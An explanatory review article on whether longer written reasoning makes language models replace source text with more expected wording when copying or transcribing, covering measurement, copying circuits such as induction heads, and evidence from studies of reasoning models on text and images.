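# Does longer reasoning make AI models replace the text in front of them with more plausible text?

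## What substitution is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use language models to copy text, for example when quoting a clause of a contract or transcribing a scanned letter. The output is then right only if it matches the source, but sometimes the model writes a likelier wording than the one on the page. If the source reads "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", a faithful copy keeps "owl", but a model may write "own". The changed sentence reads so naturally that someone checking it without the original would find nothing wrong.

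McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) created that sentence for an experiment in *Embers of Autoregression*. They took ordinary news sentences, changed one word in each to a grammatical but unlikely word no more than two letter-edits away, and encoded the result in a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places. Then they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode it. GPT-4 turned "owl" back into "own" and "otters" into "others". Both models gave the original, likelier wording more often than the correct one. Decoding is harder than copying, so this error is related to the copying error but not the same. The paper also cites an earlier test by McKenzie and others, in which models that only had to repeat a sentence containing a typo often fixed the typo.

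The *source text* is the words or characters present in the prompt, image, recording or tool result (the output that another program returns to the model). The *expected text* is what the model would predict in the same place from its training and the surrounding context. A *substitution* is an error in which the model outputs the expected text where the source text differs. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the open question is whether more of that reasoning makes substitution more frequent.

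Copying, transcription and quotation differ in what the model is given. In copying, the prompt contains the source as text. In transcription, the model gets an image or a recording and must work out the characters from shapes or sounds. In quotation, it gets a longer document and must find a passage, reproduce it and stop in the right place. (Quoting from memory, with no document present, is recall, which is a different problem.) *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores copying and quotation by exact match, so a single wrong character or a misplaced ending makes the whole answer a failure. This is strict, but some text, such as a password, is useless if one character is wrong.

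### Errors that resemble substitution

Misreading is the error most similar to substitution. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 systems for optical character recognition (OCR, turning pictures of text into text) on 175 scanned pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. They treat an "e" read as a "c" on a decayed scan as an ordinary recognition error. They class a plausible word as a hallucination if it has no support in the image or contradicts it.

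Substitution is the part of that class where the source is legible but the output replaces it with something else. Gardella and colleagues found it in two forms. Some models silently and inconsistently corrected spelling. Although the prompt asked for the original spelling, Qwen 3.6, an open model from Alibaba, corrected the misspelt "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. Others replaced a person's name with another person's, or one country with another, mostly where the scan was clear. The plausibility of the new names suggests that the models would have predicted them there, but nobody measured those predictions.

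Omission drops source text without replacing it. Runaway generation has two forms. A model may repeat fragments in a loop, which Gardella and colleagues often saw after long rows of dots, or it may copy faithfully but fail to stop. Zhang and colleagues count the failure to stop as a boundary overrun. They classify a plausible wrong token in the middle of a passage separately, and that error is much closer to substitution.

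Invention adds text where no source text exists. Given a patch of film with nothing readable on it, most of the models that Gardella and colleagues compared wrote plausible words, and different models wrote different ones, even though the prompt offered a mark for illegible text. These words presumably come from the same expectations that produce substitutions, but they don't replace any source text.

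Deliberate paraphrase is not an error if the user wanted it, but models also tidy text unasked. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that training that rewards helpful, concise answers may pull a model towards summarising long, repetitive material when the task is to reproduce it. A fair test therefore needs an explicit instruction to copy the text exactly. If the instruction is only to give "the text", some of the corrections counted as errors may be sensible readings of a vague request.

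### Tokens and reasoning budgets

The small pieces that a model predicts are tokens, each a word or part of a word. As Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, the main training task is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, predict the one that follows. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the mathematics. The probability of a whole text is a product in which each token depends on all the tokens before it:

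P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it, and repeats the process. Copying works the same way. The source text is among the earlier tokens and should make the right next token overwhelmingly probable, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this, and small chances of error add up over a long passage. With an average of one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token copy is perfect only about 37% of the time.

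Extended reasoning, also called thinking or chain of thought, is text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one request, according to its developer guide. The user does not see this raw text, but it takes up space in the model's context, so the model predicts the answer from both the source text and the reasoning.

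The reasoning budget is the amount of extended reasoning that the user requests or allows, set as a number of tokens or an effort level. OpenAI's levels run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though few models accept them all. The amount of reasoning a model does can differ from the budget requested. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide to its Claude models, describes the effort level as soft guidance and explains that at lower levels a model may skip reasoning on a simple request. A request to copy a paragraph looks simple, so a model may do no reasoning at either "low" or "medium". An experimenter comparing the two levels therefore has to check how many reasoning tokens each answer used.

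The natural baseline, no reasoning, is also getting harder to obtain. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set the effort to "none". The Amazon Web Services page *Adaptive thinking* lists several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, on which users cannot turn thinking off. Tests of such models usually compare a little reasoning with a lot.

### Evidence against expectation

Why would a model with the right word in front of it write another one? The simplest account uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form, for one place in a text, it reads:

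odds of actual to expected wording = strength of evidence × prior odds

The *prior* is the probability that a reader or model gives to a wording before looking at the source text, and the prior odds are the ratio of two wordings' priors. The strength of evidence is the probability of seeing these particular marks if the source contains the actual wording, divided by the probability of seeing them if it contains the expected wording.

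The prior and the evidence can favour different words. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "a bridge of their" the prior favours "own" over "owl" by 10,000 to 1. If the print is clear and the evidence favours "owl" by 1,000,000 to 1, the odds for "owl" are 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100, or 100 to 1 in favour. If the print is blurred and the evidence favours "owl" by only 100 to 1, the odds are 100 × 1/10,000 = 1/100, or 100 to 1 against. The two words are equally likely when the evidence favours "owl" by 10,000 to 1, which exactly offsets the prior. If the prior is sound, a reader who chooses "own" in the blurred case has made a good bet, even though the printed word is "owl".

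McCoy and colleagues explain how the prior can affect a model's output even when the text in the prompt is perfectly clear. In a task with a single correct output, a perfect model would give every other output zero probability, so the prior would have no effect. But a trained network only estimates how well each output fits the input, so several candidates keep some probability and the prior helps determine which one is chosen. Consistent with this, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the sentences in their test correctly when the answer was probable text and 13% when it was improbable, though the cipher was the same.

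For images, there is more direct evidence that blur matters. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page image into a small number of tokens at varying levels of coarseness. They replaced key words on the page with absurd lookalikes, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". Across the three modes they tested, average precision fell by 11.2 points in the coarsest and 0.6 points in the finest. Precision covers every kind of error, so these figures do not isolate substitution, but some individual errors are clearly substitutions, such as when the model returned "ayreadl" as "already".

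This account describes what an ideal reasoner would do with the same information, not the circuits inside a model. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume models compute a prior and a likelihood. Ku and colleagues place such accounts at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, rather than the steps or hardware that produce an answer. Bayesian models of human memory are also accounts at this level. The account is useful even where a model follows it only roughly. It distinguishes two possible effects of extra reasoning. The reasoning could strengthen the evidence, for instance by spelling out a doubtful word letter by letter, or it could add context that makes the expected wording seem even more likely.

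### Altered items and the substitution rate

On ordinary text, the expected wording mostly matches the actual wording, so a model that guesses well produces the same copy as one that reads well. The difference shows only where an experimenter has changed the text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models (VLMs, which take images as well as text) on a benchmark of altered documents. Google's Gemini-3-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B each got 0.35% of words wrong on unaltered English pages. On words with scrambled letters, Gemini got 0.6% wrong and Qwen 3.0%. Over a quarter of Qwen's errors on those words restored the original spelling, while none of Gemini's did.

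The *substitution rate* is the share of all deliberately altered items that the model returns in their expected form. Lee and colleagues report that 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors on scrambled words restored the original word, and in places they describe this figure as the share of altered words rewritten. But the model got only 3% of the scrambled words wrong, so its substitution rate was about 0.8%. Another of their tests gives the rate directly, by highlighting one word on each of 500 pages and asking a related model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read it. The model returned the original word for 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of those with lookalike letters, and none of those made of random letters. The odds form would suggest this last result, because a string that shares almost nothing with the original word is very strong evidence against that word.

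The measure counts a substitution only when the model restores the original wording, so it misses cases where the model expected a different word. When Liang and colleagues scrambled "repeated" into "eepetadr", DeepSeek-OCR wrote "expected". That error surely came from the model's prior, but it would not count. The rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on how often the model writes what it expects instead of the text in front of it.

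Substitution can also be measured in text with no meaning, where a repeating pattern in the prompt creates the expectation. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) repeats a random string of four to ten letters, each an "a" or a "b", until it fills 1,000 places, then randomly flips individual letters with a probability of between 2% and 25%. The share of flipped letters that a model changes back to match the pattern when copying would be a substitution rate. The test ran Gemini at a low thinking level and Qwen with thinking off, so a difference between those two models is not evidence about reasoning.

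The effect of longer reasoning is the change in the substitution rate between two reasoning budgets, with the same model and the same items. If a model restores 12 of 200 altered sentences at low effort and 18 of the same 200 at high effort, the rate rises from 6% to 9%, an effect of +3 percentage points. Sorting the answers from a single run by reasoning length would be misleading, because models may reason longer on harder items. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the cipher task to o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable, and it tended to write more reasoning for the improbable ones. Longer reasoning would therefore be associated with more errors even if the extra reasoning had improved accuracy.

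Most published tests of transcription report neither the rate nor its change, but a total. The word error rate is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the source text, divided by the source's length N in words:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

D is the number of missing words, and I is the number of extra ones. S is the number of words that differ from the source. The field calls all of these "substitutions", which is confusing because they include misreadings. The character error rate is the same calculation on characters. In the sentence about the bridge, which has nine words and 44 characters, writing "own" for "owl" is an error in one word of nine (11%) and one character of 44 (2.3%). Writing "bridqe" for "bridge" gives the same error rates, though any reader would spot it.

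The total word error rate can even fall while substitution rises. Suppose a model copies a page of 1,000 words, 20 of which have been altered. At a low reasoning budget, the copy has 30 misreadings and 2 substitutions. At a high budget, it has 10 misreadings and 6 substitutions. The word error rate halves, from 3.2% to 1.6%, while the substitution rate triples, from 10% to 30% of the altered words.

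## How a model copies text and how expectation overrides the copy

When a language model copies text, it gives a score to every possible next token. Some parts of the model raise the score of the token that comes next in the source, and others raise the score of whatever usually follows in such a context. The scores therefore reflect both the source and expectation, although the model does not apply Bayes' rule to combine them. A substitution occurs when the expected token gets the higher score, or when the system picks tokens partly at random and happens to pick that one.

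### From the source text to the next token

Suppose a prompt contains a note about Michael Faraday and asks for an exact copy, and the model has just written "Michael". Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens and gives each one a number. The model turns each number into a long list of values, which is the model's internal state at that token. It then updates these states in a series of layers.

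Each layer contains attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the state at the current token. In an early layer, one head records at each token which token came before it, so the state at "Faraday" includes the fact that "Michael" preceded it. In a later layer, another head, called an induction head, finds the token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token. Here the current token is "Michael", so the induction head attends to the earlier "Faraday" and raises the score of "Faraday" as the next token.

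The model then adds up all the contributions to each token's score and converts the totals into probabilities. Only the difference between two scores matters for their relative probability:

P(a) / P(b) = e^(score of a − score of b)

These scores are in nats. A token with a lead of 1 nat is 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and one with a lead of 2 nats is about 7 times as probable.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the discovery of induction heads to a two-layer toy model that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues argued, mostly from behavioural evidence, that large models rely on them too. Later work still treats them as central. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong ones in all eight small models it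 examined. However, switching off the best induction head affected copying no more than switching off the other main part of its layer, which processes each token's state separately.

Matching on one token is often ambiguous, because the note may also mention Michael Jordan. Matching on a longer stretch of preceding text usually resolves the ambiguity. In random text, a few tokens are enough to identify one place, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy such text almost perfectly. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) found perfect copying of passages from new research papers. In meaningless "lorem ipsum" paragraphs of about 500 tokens, errors arose mainly where the same token had different successors in different places. A model that picks the wrong successor continues from another part of the source, which doesn't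 necessarily mean it has replaced the text with something more plausible.

A model could avoid this ambiguity by tracking its position and copying the 40th token after the 39th, whatever the words are. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* concludes that models mix position tracking with context matching. In a small model the researchers trained to copy, some heads attended to the markers around the source, which could serve as anchors for counting, while others matched local context. When the model miscopied one string, its last layer attended to the right token and also to nearby wrong tokens at regular intervals.

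### Copying tokens and copying words

Induction heads of this kind copy one token at a time and don't depend on what the text means. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a separate group that copies whole words. They built prompts in which a string of random tokens appeared twice, followed each time by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing". They then transplanted the output of one head at a time into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens. If the transplant raised the probability of the word's second token, two places ahead, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find token-level heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the next token. The highest-scoring heads of the two kinds overlapped little.

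Next they disabled the top-ranked heads of each kind by fixing their outputs at an average value. The models had to complete lists of ten words by copying, translating or giving synonyms and antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the word-level heads (the paper calls them concept heads) damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left copying intact. Disabling the token-level heads ruined the copying of nonsense tokens, but the model could still translate and copy English words. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear because disabling its token-level heads also damaged the tasks that depend on meaning.

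Whole sentences turned from verbatim copies into paraphrases. With its top 32 token-level heads disabled, Llama-2-7B changed "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote a shorter command with the same effect. Pythia paraphrased much more loosely and added an opinion that was not in the source.

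These are individual examples, and Feucht and colleagues did not measure how often the model paraphrased. The word lists contained ordinary, correctly spelt words, so they could not reveal a substitution either. Still, the experiment shows that a model can carry the meaning of a sentence without its exact wording, as people can. In an undamaged model, both routes operate at once and support the same output for a normal word. They can support different outputs when the source contains something that resembles a word but isn't one.

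### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

The model's training also affects the scores. Researchers usually study this effect by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asking for the capital of Poland. "London" is the source text and "Warsaw" is the expected text. These results are only indirect evidence about copying, because the task is question answering and a model that says "Warsaw" may be giving the user what they want.

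Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran such tests on 31 models with six kinds of fact. On average the models gave the stored answer 24% of the time, and larger models did so more often. For capitals, about half the models also relied on memory more when people write about the country often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Llama model, which followed the prompt 85% of the time on the facts it had learned least firmly and 54% of the time on those it had learned most firmly.

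The wording of the question mattered even more. Rephrasing it as a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course", shifted Qwen3-14B's use of stored answers by 95 percentage points. An explicit instruction to copy exactly might therefore have a large effect too. Training for reasoning did not make models rely more on memory in this test. The reasoning versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 gave stored answers 5 points less often than the base versions, which had only the initial training on text, while the ordinary instruction-following versions gave them 21 points more often than the base versions. But the main test used only the first ten tokens of each reply, so it doesn't measure the effect of a long chain of thought.

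Fouilhé and colleagues found that the prompt's answer and the stored answer separated clearly only in the second half of the model's layers. They measured this by converting the internal state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. Earlier researchers tried to sort attention heads into "context heads", which promote the prompt's answer, and "memory heads", which promote the stored one. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that this division is unstable. In Gemma-2B, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when a single sentence in the prompt contradicted stored knowledge. When the false claim came in a coherent paragraph, removing two of those four heads lowered that probability.

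Other parts of the model hold copying back. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) disabled 12 neurons in the last layer of a small model, Phi-1.5. Of the answers that had come from stored knowledge, only 0.4% switched to the prompt's version, against 0.2% when they disabled random neurons. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) pushed the internal states of three small models along a direction that separates relevant from irrelevant context. Making a model copy took a push a tenth as strong as making it ignore the prompt and answer from stored knowledge, and it worked at more places in the input. This suggests that copying is easier to trigger than recall, at least in models of one or two billion parameters.

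The most detailed circuit so far is in Gao and Gao's *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). They gave models of three to four billion parameters a list of sentences with invented labels and asked for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads retrieved the matching label from the prompt. None directly added more than 0.2 nats to the answer's score, so a lead of 1.3 nats needed at least seven of them. About two dozen "brake" heads lowered the score of the most recently seen label, and removing them nearly tripled the right label's lead. When the labels were real words whose meanings suggested an answer, these heads carried only the part of the lead that came from the examples in the prompt, while the part that came from word meaning arose elsewhere in the model. The task was labelling, not transcription, but the result supports the idea that models add many small contributions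 from the prompt to separate contributions from prior knowledge.

### A misspelt word

These contributions conflict when the text contains a misspelling. One example is "doctro" for "doctor", a typo in *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenisers. "Doctor" is common enough to be a single token in many vocabularies, but the typo can split it into unfamiliar pieces, perhaps "doc" and "tro". The two spellings look almost the same to a person, but the model would then receive one number for "doctor" and two unrelated numbers for "doctro".

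The model then sometimes recovers the intended word from a misspelling. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) swapped, deleted or inserted letters in common words and examined the states inside Llama2-7B. In the middle layers, the state at the last piece of a misspelt word was closer to the correct word than to any other token in about 40% of cases. For correctly spelt words that they had split artificially, the figure was over 80%. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how twelve models join such split words. Attention carries a weak signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the other part of the layer combines the signal with the last piece. Most of this happens in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Busigin and Pinter did not test whether misspellings go through the same process, but if they do, the model has often recognised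 the intended word well before it produces its output.

An example with invented scores shows how this could affect a copy. The model has copied the source up to "doctro" and must now choose between "doc", the first piece of the misspelling, and "doctor".

| Contribution to the score (invented, in nats) | "doc" | "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level copying | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Word-level copying | 0.5 | 3.5 |
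| Prediction from context | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 9.0 | 8.0 |

"Doc" leads by 1 nat. If these are the only serious candidates, it has a probability of 73%, and a system that always takes the top score copies it correctly. Now suppose the surrounding text makes a doctor more likely, for example by mentioning a hospital, and the context's contribution to "doctor" rises from 4.5 to 6.0. The totals become 9.0 for "Doc" and 9.5 for "doctor", so "doctor" has a probability of 62% and the same system corrects the spelling. If each head added as little as those that Gao and Gao measured, a change of 1.5 nats would take at least eight heads.

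The same change would hardly matter if the copy had a large lead. A lead of 7 nats means odds of about 1,100 to 1, and losing 1.5 nats still leaves odds of about 245 to 1. So added context, including a model's own reasoning, should change the output mainly where the scores were already close.

The misspelling is also harder to copy because it takes two tokens. After writing "doc", the model must still choose "tro" over "tor". If it does so 90% of the time, the chance of a faithful copy falls from 73% to 66%. "Doc" followed by "tor" also looks the same as the single token "doctor". *Say Anything but This* (2026) suggests that this ambiguity explains some failures when models have to replace a word, because the model may swap one sequence of tokens for another that displays as the same text.

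A model also receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it has to learn how each token is spelt from its training. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) asked models to spell single tokens letter by letter. LLaMA3-8B got 94% right and Amber-6.7B only 59%, with more errors on later letters. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B models were asked to fix any typos in correctly spelt words that had been split into tokens at unusual points. They could repeat over 90% of these words, but did no better than chance at distinguishing them from real misspellings, which leaves little basis for keeping a misspelling when copying text.

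### Which strings should be at risk

What follows are predictions from this machinery, with the evidence that bears on each.

Near-words, such as typos, old spellings, and surnames one letter away from a famous one, should be at high risk of substitution, especially when the expected word is a common single token and fits the context. Kaplan and colleagues examined internal states but did not ask the model to copy the misspellings. Doing so would test directly whether word-level recognition drives substitution. If it does, the model should more often correct the misspellings that its middle layers match to the right word than those they don't. Model size could increase or reduce substitution. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models answer questions better when the input has typos, which may mean that they recover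 the intended words more often. But they may also be better at copying the typos exactly.

Models should also risk miscopying familiar phrases with one word changed, and the more familiar the phrase, the greater the risk should be. But if the new word is an ordinary word, both copying routes support it and only the prediction from context works against it. With a misspelling, the word-level route can also favour the expected form. So when the expectation is equally strong, a model should copy a changed proverb correctly more often than a misspelt word.

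Almost-regular sequences, such as a repeating pattern with a few exceptions, should also be at risk. The letters before an exception match many places in the source, and at most of those places the pattern continues as usual. Context matching then makes the wrong letter more likely, even if the model has no stored knowledge of the string. In the test with randomly flipped letters, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* found that accuracy fell as more of the repetitions survived intact, for all three models and every pattern length. This fits the prediction but does not confirm it, because the score does not distinguish flipped letters restored to the pattern from missing or extra letters. Guo and colleagues found a different error with long runs of one repeated letter, where models often stop too early or carry on too long.

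Random strings that don't closely resemble any expected text should be the safest from substitution, because neither word-level copying nor stored knowledge would produce a particular alternative. Tokenisation also helps, because less of the spelling is hidden inside each token. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found that a token covers an average of 1.9 characters in a random string, compared with 3.2 in English.

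Models can still make other errors, particularly in long copies. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* tested how well open models copy lists of numbers into program code. With 100 numbers, gpt-oss-20b made a perfect copy in 99% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 67%. With 300 numbers, no model made a perfect copy in any run.

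## What written reasoning puts between the source and the output

A model generates its copy from both the source text and its own reasoning, so more reasoning could raise the substitution rate in four ways. The model may restate the source and then copy the restatement. The source may get a smaller share of the model's attention as the reasoning grows. The model may decide while reasoning that an odd word is a mistake and correct it. Developers may also have trained the model with rewards for right answers, which do little to protect exact wording.

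Reasoning could also make substitution less frequent. The model could spell out a doubtful string, work out that an oddity is deliberate, repeat the instruction to copy exactly, or check a draft against the source. Much of the evidence on both sides is indirect, because it comes from models that answer questions about images.

These effects work against each other, so the net result could go either way. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 ordinary models and 8 reasoning models on 12 kinds of task with images. When they told the ordinary models to reason before answering, average performance fell by 4.8% on counting objects, 4.6% on visual grounding (locating the object a phrase describes) and 3.3% on questions that need general knowledge. It rose by 6.1% on mathematics and 0.8% on reading text in images.

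That reading test is the closest of the twelve to transcription, but it is still quite different. Its 400 questions had short answers, such as which letter appears on a hat, and a change of 0.8% is about three questions per model. The test did not use deliberately altered text, so a model that guessed well would also have scored well. In a separate comparison, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking scored 2.0% lower on text reading than the ordinary Gemini-2.0-Flash, but the two differ in training as well as in how much they reason.

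### Copying a restatement

Suppose a model restates a source five times, each time working from its latest version. If each restatement keeps 99% of the altered words, the share that survives is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

or about 95%. If every loss is a return to the expected wording, the substitution rate is about 5%, against 1% for a single copy. For a page with 20 altered words, the chance that all of them survive falls from 82% to 37%. A lost word is also unlikely to come back, because the restored wording now agrees with both the latest copy and the model's expectation.

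This calculation assumes that errors are random and that the model never returns to the source. If the same 1% of words are miscopied every time and the others never are, five restatements do no more harm than one. Restating could even help if the model made five fresh copies from the source and took the majority version of each word. A word would then be wrong only if at least three copies got it wrong, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000 if errors are independent. But substitutions are not independent, because the same prior favours the same wrong word in every copy.

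Late in their reasoning, models can depend mostly on their own text. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, maths problems with diagrams, leaving out those it could solve without the picture. They interrupted its reasoning at one of eight points, removed the image and let the model finish. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20%, but removing it halfway only lowered the score from 43.1 to 40.9. This is causal evidence, because the experimenters changed only the image. However, a maths problem may require only a length and an angle from the diagram, which the model can write down early, while an exact copy of a page requires every character.

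In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made models restate questions by transcribing them. They turned text questions into images and compared answering directly from the image, after transcribing it, and from the transcript alone. With only the transcript, the model could not go back and correct a transcription error. On school maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% directly, 77.9% after transcribing and 68.2% from the transcript alone. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, improved instead, scoring 42.5%, 73.9% and 87.9% in the same order. Most models skipped their step-by-step working when the question came as an image, and transcribing probably restored it.

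These results show a causal effect on answers, but they do not show that restored wording caused GPT-5.2's drop. Across models and tasks, the transcripts' word error rate correlated only weakly with accuracy (r = 0.16), likely because one wrong operator can ruin a calculation while many other errors don't affect it.

Errors in the reasoning tend to reappear in the answer. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked two reasoning models for mentions of objects that were not in the picture. Most answers contained such an error when the reasoning did, and almost none did otherwise. They call this a causal analysis, but they only sorted finished outputs, so the evidence is correlational. A confusing picture could have caused the errors in both places. A causal test of copying would change one word in the model's reasoning, leave the source unchanged, and check which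 version the model copies.

### A smaller share of attention

Attention weights follow the same exponential rule as token probabilities, so extra text dilutes them, but unevenly. In an invented example, an attention head locates the next source token in a context of 600 tokens, and the right token's match score is 10 nats higher than any other's. That token gets 97% of the head's attention, and still gets 80% after 5,000 tokens of unrelated reasoning. With a lead of only 7 nats, its share drops from 65% to 16%. A restatement draws more attention away from the source than unrelated text does, because it matches the preceding words as well as the source does. One equally good match roughly halves the source's share.

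*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models that reason about images with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. On five benchmarks, the reasoning models hallucinated more, giving more answers that the image did not support. The paper also analysed attention in one reasoning model, which attended less to the image and more to the instruction than its ordinary counterpart did. Longer reasoning increased this shift.

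The experiments varied the length of reasoning by capping the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" to prolong the reasoning, and pushing the model's internal states in the direction that separates long reasoning from short. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell, peaking earlier on questions about what the image shows than on mathematics. On both, an empty reasoning block gave worse results than normal reasoning. The perception tests covered only about 0 to 300 tokens of reasoning, which is little by current standards.

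To summarise the balance, Liu, Xu and colleagues defined a measure called RH-AUC. At each reasoning length, they record R, the accuracy on reasoning questions, and H, the accuracy on perception questions. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the points by R and compute the area under the curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ + Hᵢ₊₁) / 2

Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63, where higher is better. Suppose a model has R of 40%, 50% and 60% at three lengths, and H of 60%, 62% and 55%. After rescaling, R is 0, 0.5 and 1, H is 0.71, 1 and 0, and the area is 0.68. H of 60%, 60.2% and 59.5% would give the same area, assuming the paper rescales each model separately. The score therefore reflects whether perception holds up when reasoning is at its best, but not how many points perception loses.

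Later work confirms that attention to the image declines, but not that the decline causes the errors. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, studied three small reasoning models on three benchmarks. Annotators marked the parts of each image needed for the answer. Attention to those parts fell by more than half on average in every combination of model and benchmark, and by 91% in one. It fell in the great majority of responses, including correct ones. On HallusionBench, which contains altered pictures, attention to the image was lower throughout in wrong responses than in correct ones. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, it started higher in wrong responses and only later fell below the level in correct ones.

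Raghu and Pandev call their evidence correlational. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) links fading attention to hallucinated words, but its evidence is also correlational.

Models can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found this in several families of models, although their tests did not involve long reasoning. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes the same failure with altered pictures, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. The model attended to the altered detail but gave the answer for the usual version, which is the visual counterpart of a substitution. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) found that faulty reasoning came with prolonged but ineffective attention to the image. In a manual inspection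 of 200 hallucinations, *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) attributed about 16% to faulty perception, 20% to drifting reasoning and 10% to both, which leaves at least half unexplained.

Interventions provide better evidence. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, put the image back into the context at four points during the reasoning. Attention to the image jumped, and final accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with normal reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues raised accuracy by highlighting the regions the model was already attending to. Access to the source therefore affects errors. But both changes also make the source easier to use, so they do not isolate the effect of attention, and a gain of 1.5% suggests that lost attention is only part of the problem. The effect could be smaller in text, because the attention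 heads that copy can locate the right passage by matching exact tokens.

### Reasoning towards a correction

Tian and colleagues also tested whether further reasoning leads models to abandon right answers. They interrupted the reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or declined, and on two benchmarks with demanding images it ended more than 2% below its peak. Because the model and the questions stayed the same, this is causal evidence that continuing to reason can reduce accuracy.

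Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify the errors of one model, Vision-R1. Misread images accounted for 55% and faulty logic for 33%. In many of the misread cases, the model would have answered correctly at an earlier point in its reasoning. They report 32% for these cases, apparently as a share of all errors. They count a case if any earlier answer was right, so lucky guesses inflate the figure, especially on yes-or-no questions.

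An example from Raghu and Pandev is closer to substitution. They asked GLM-4.6V-Flash nearly identical questions about an altered map and an unaltered one. With the altered map, the model began by examining the image but then reasoned from prior knowledge and answered incorrectly. The same knowledge led to the right answer for the unaltered map. The model's confidence was similar in both cases (87% and 90%), so it would not have flagged the error.

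This kind of reasoning often works, which makes it hard to train away. Jin and colleagues show GPT-4.1 a chequered board and ask whether two tiles are the same colour. The model writes that one looks much darker, recognises a famous optical illusion and correctly concludes that they are the same. The same argument would have produced a wrong answer if someone had repainted one of the tiles. A model could similarly recognise "doctro" as a common typing error and correct it, which helps when editing an essay but is a mistake when the task is to copy the text exactly.

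The same observation could instead lead the model to keep the odd spelling, if it concludes that the spelling is deliberate. But a model can notice a problem and still respond wrongly. When Jin and colleagues hid important parts of images behind mosaics, reasoning models expressed more doubt about what they saw but seldom declined to answer. The experiment shows that hiding parts of the images caused the models to express more doubt, but it does not test whether a model that notices an odd spelling will preserve it.

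### Rewards for right answers

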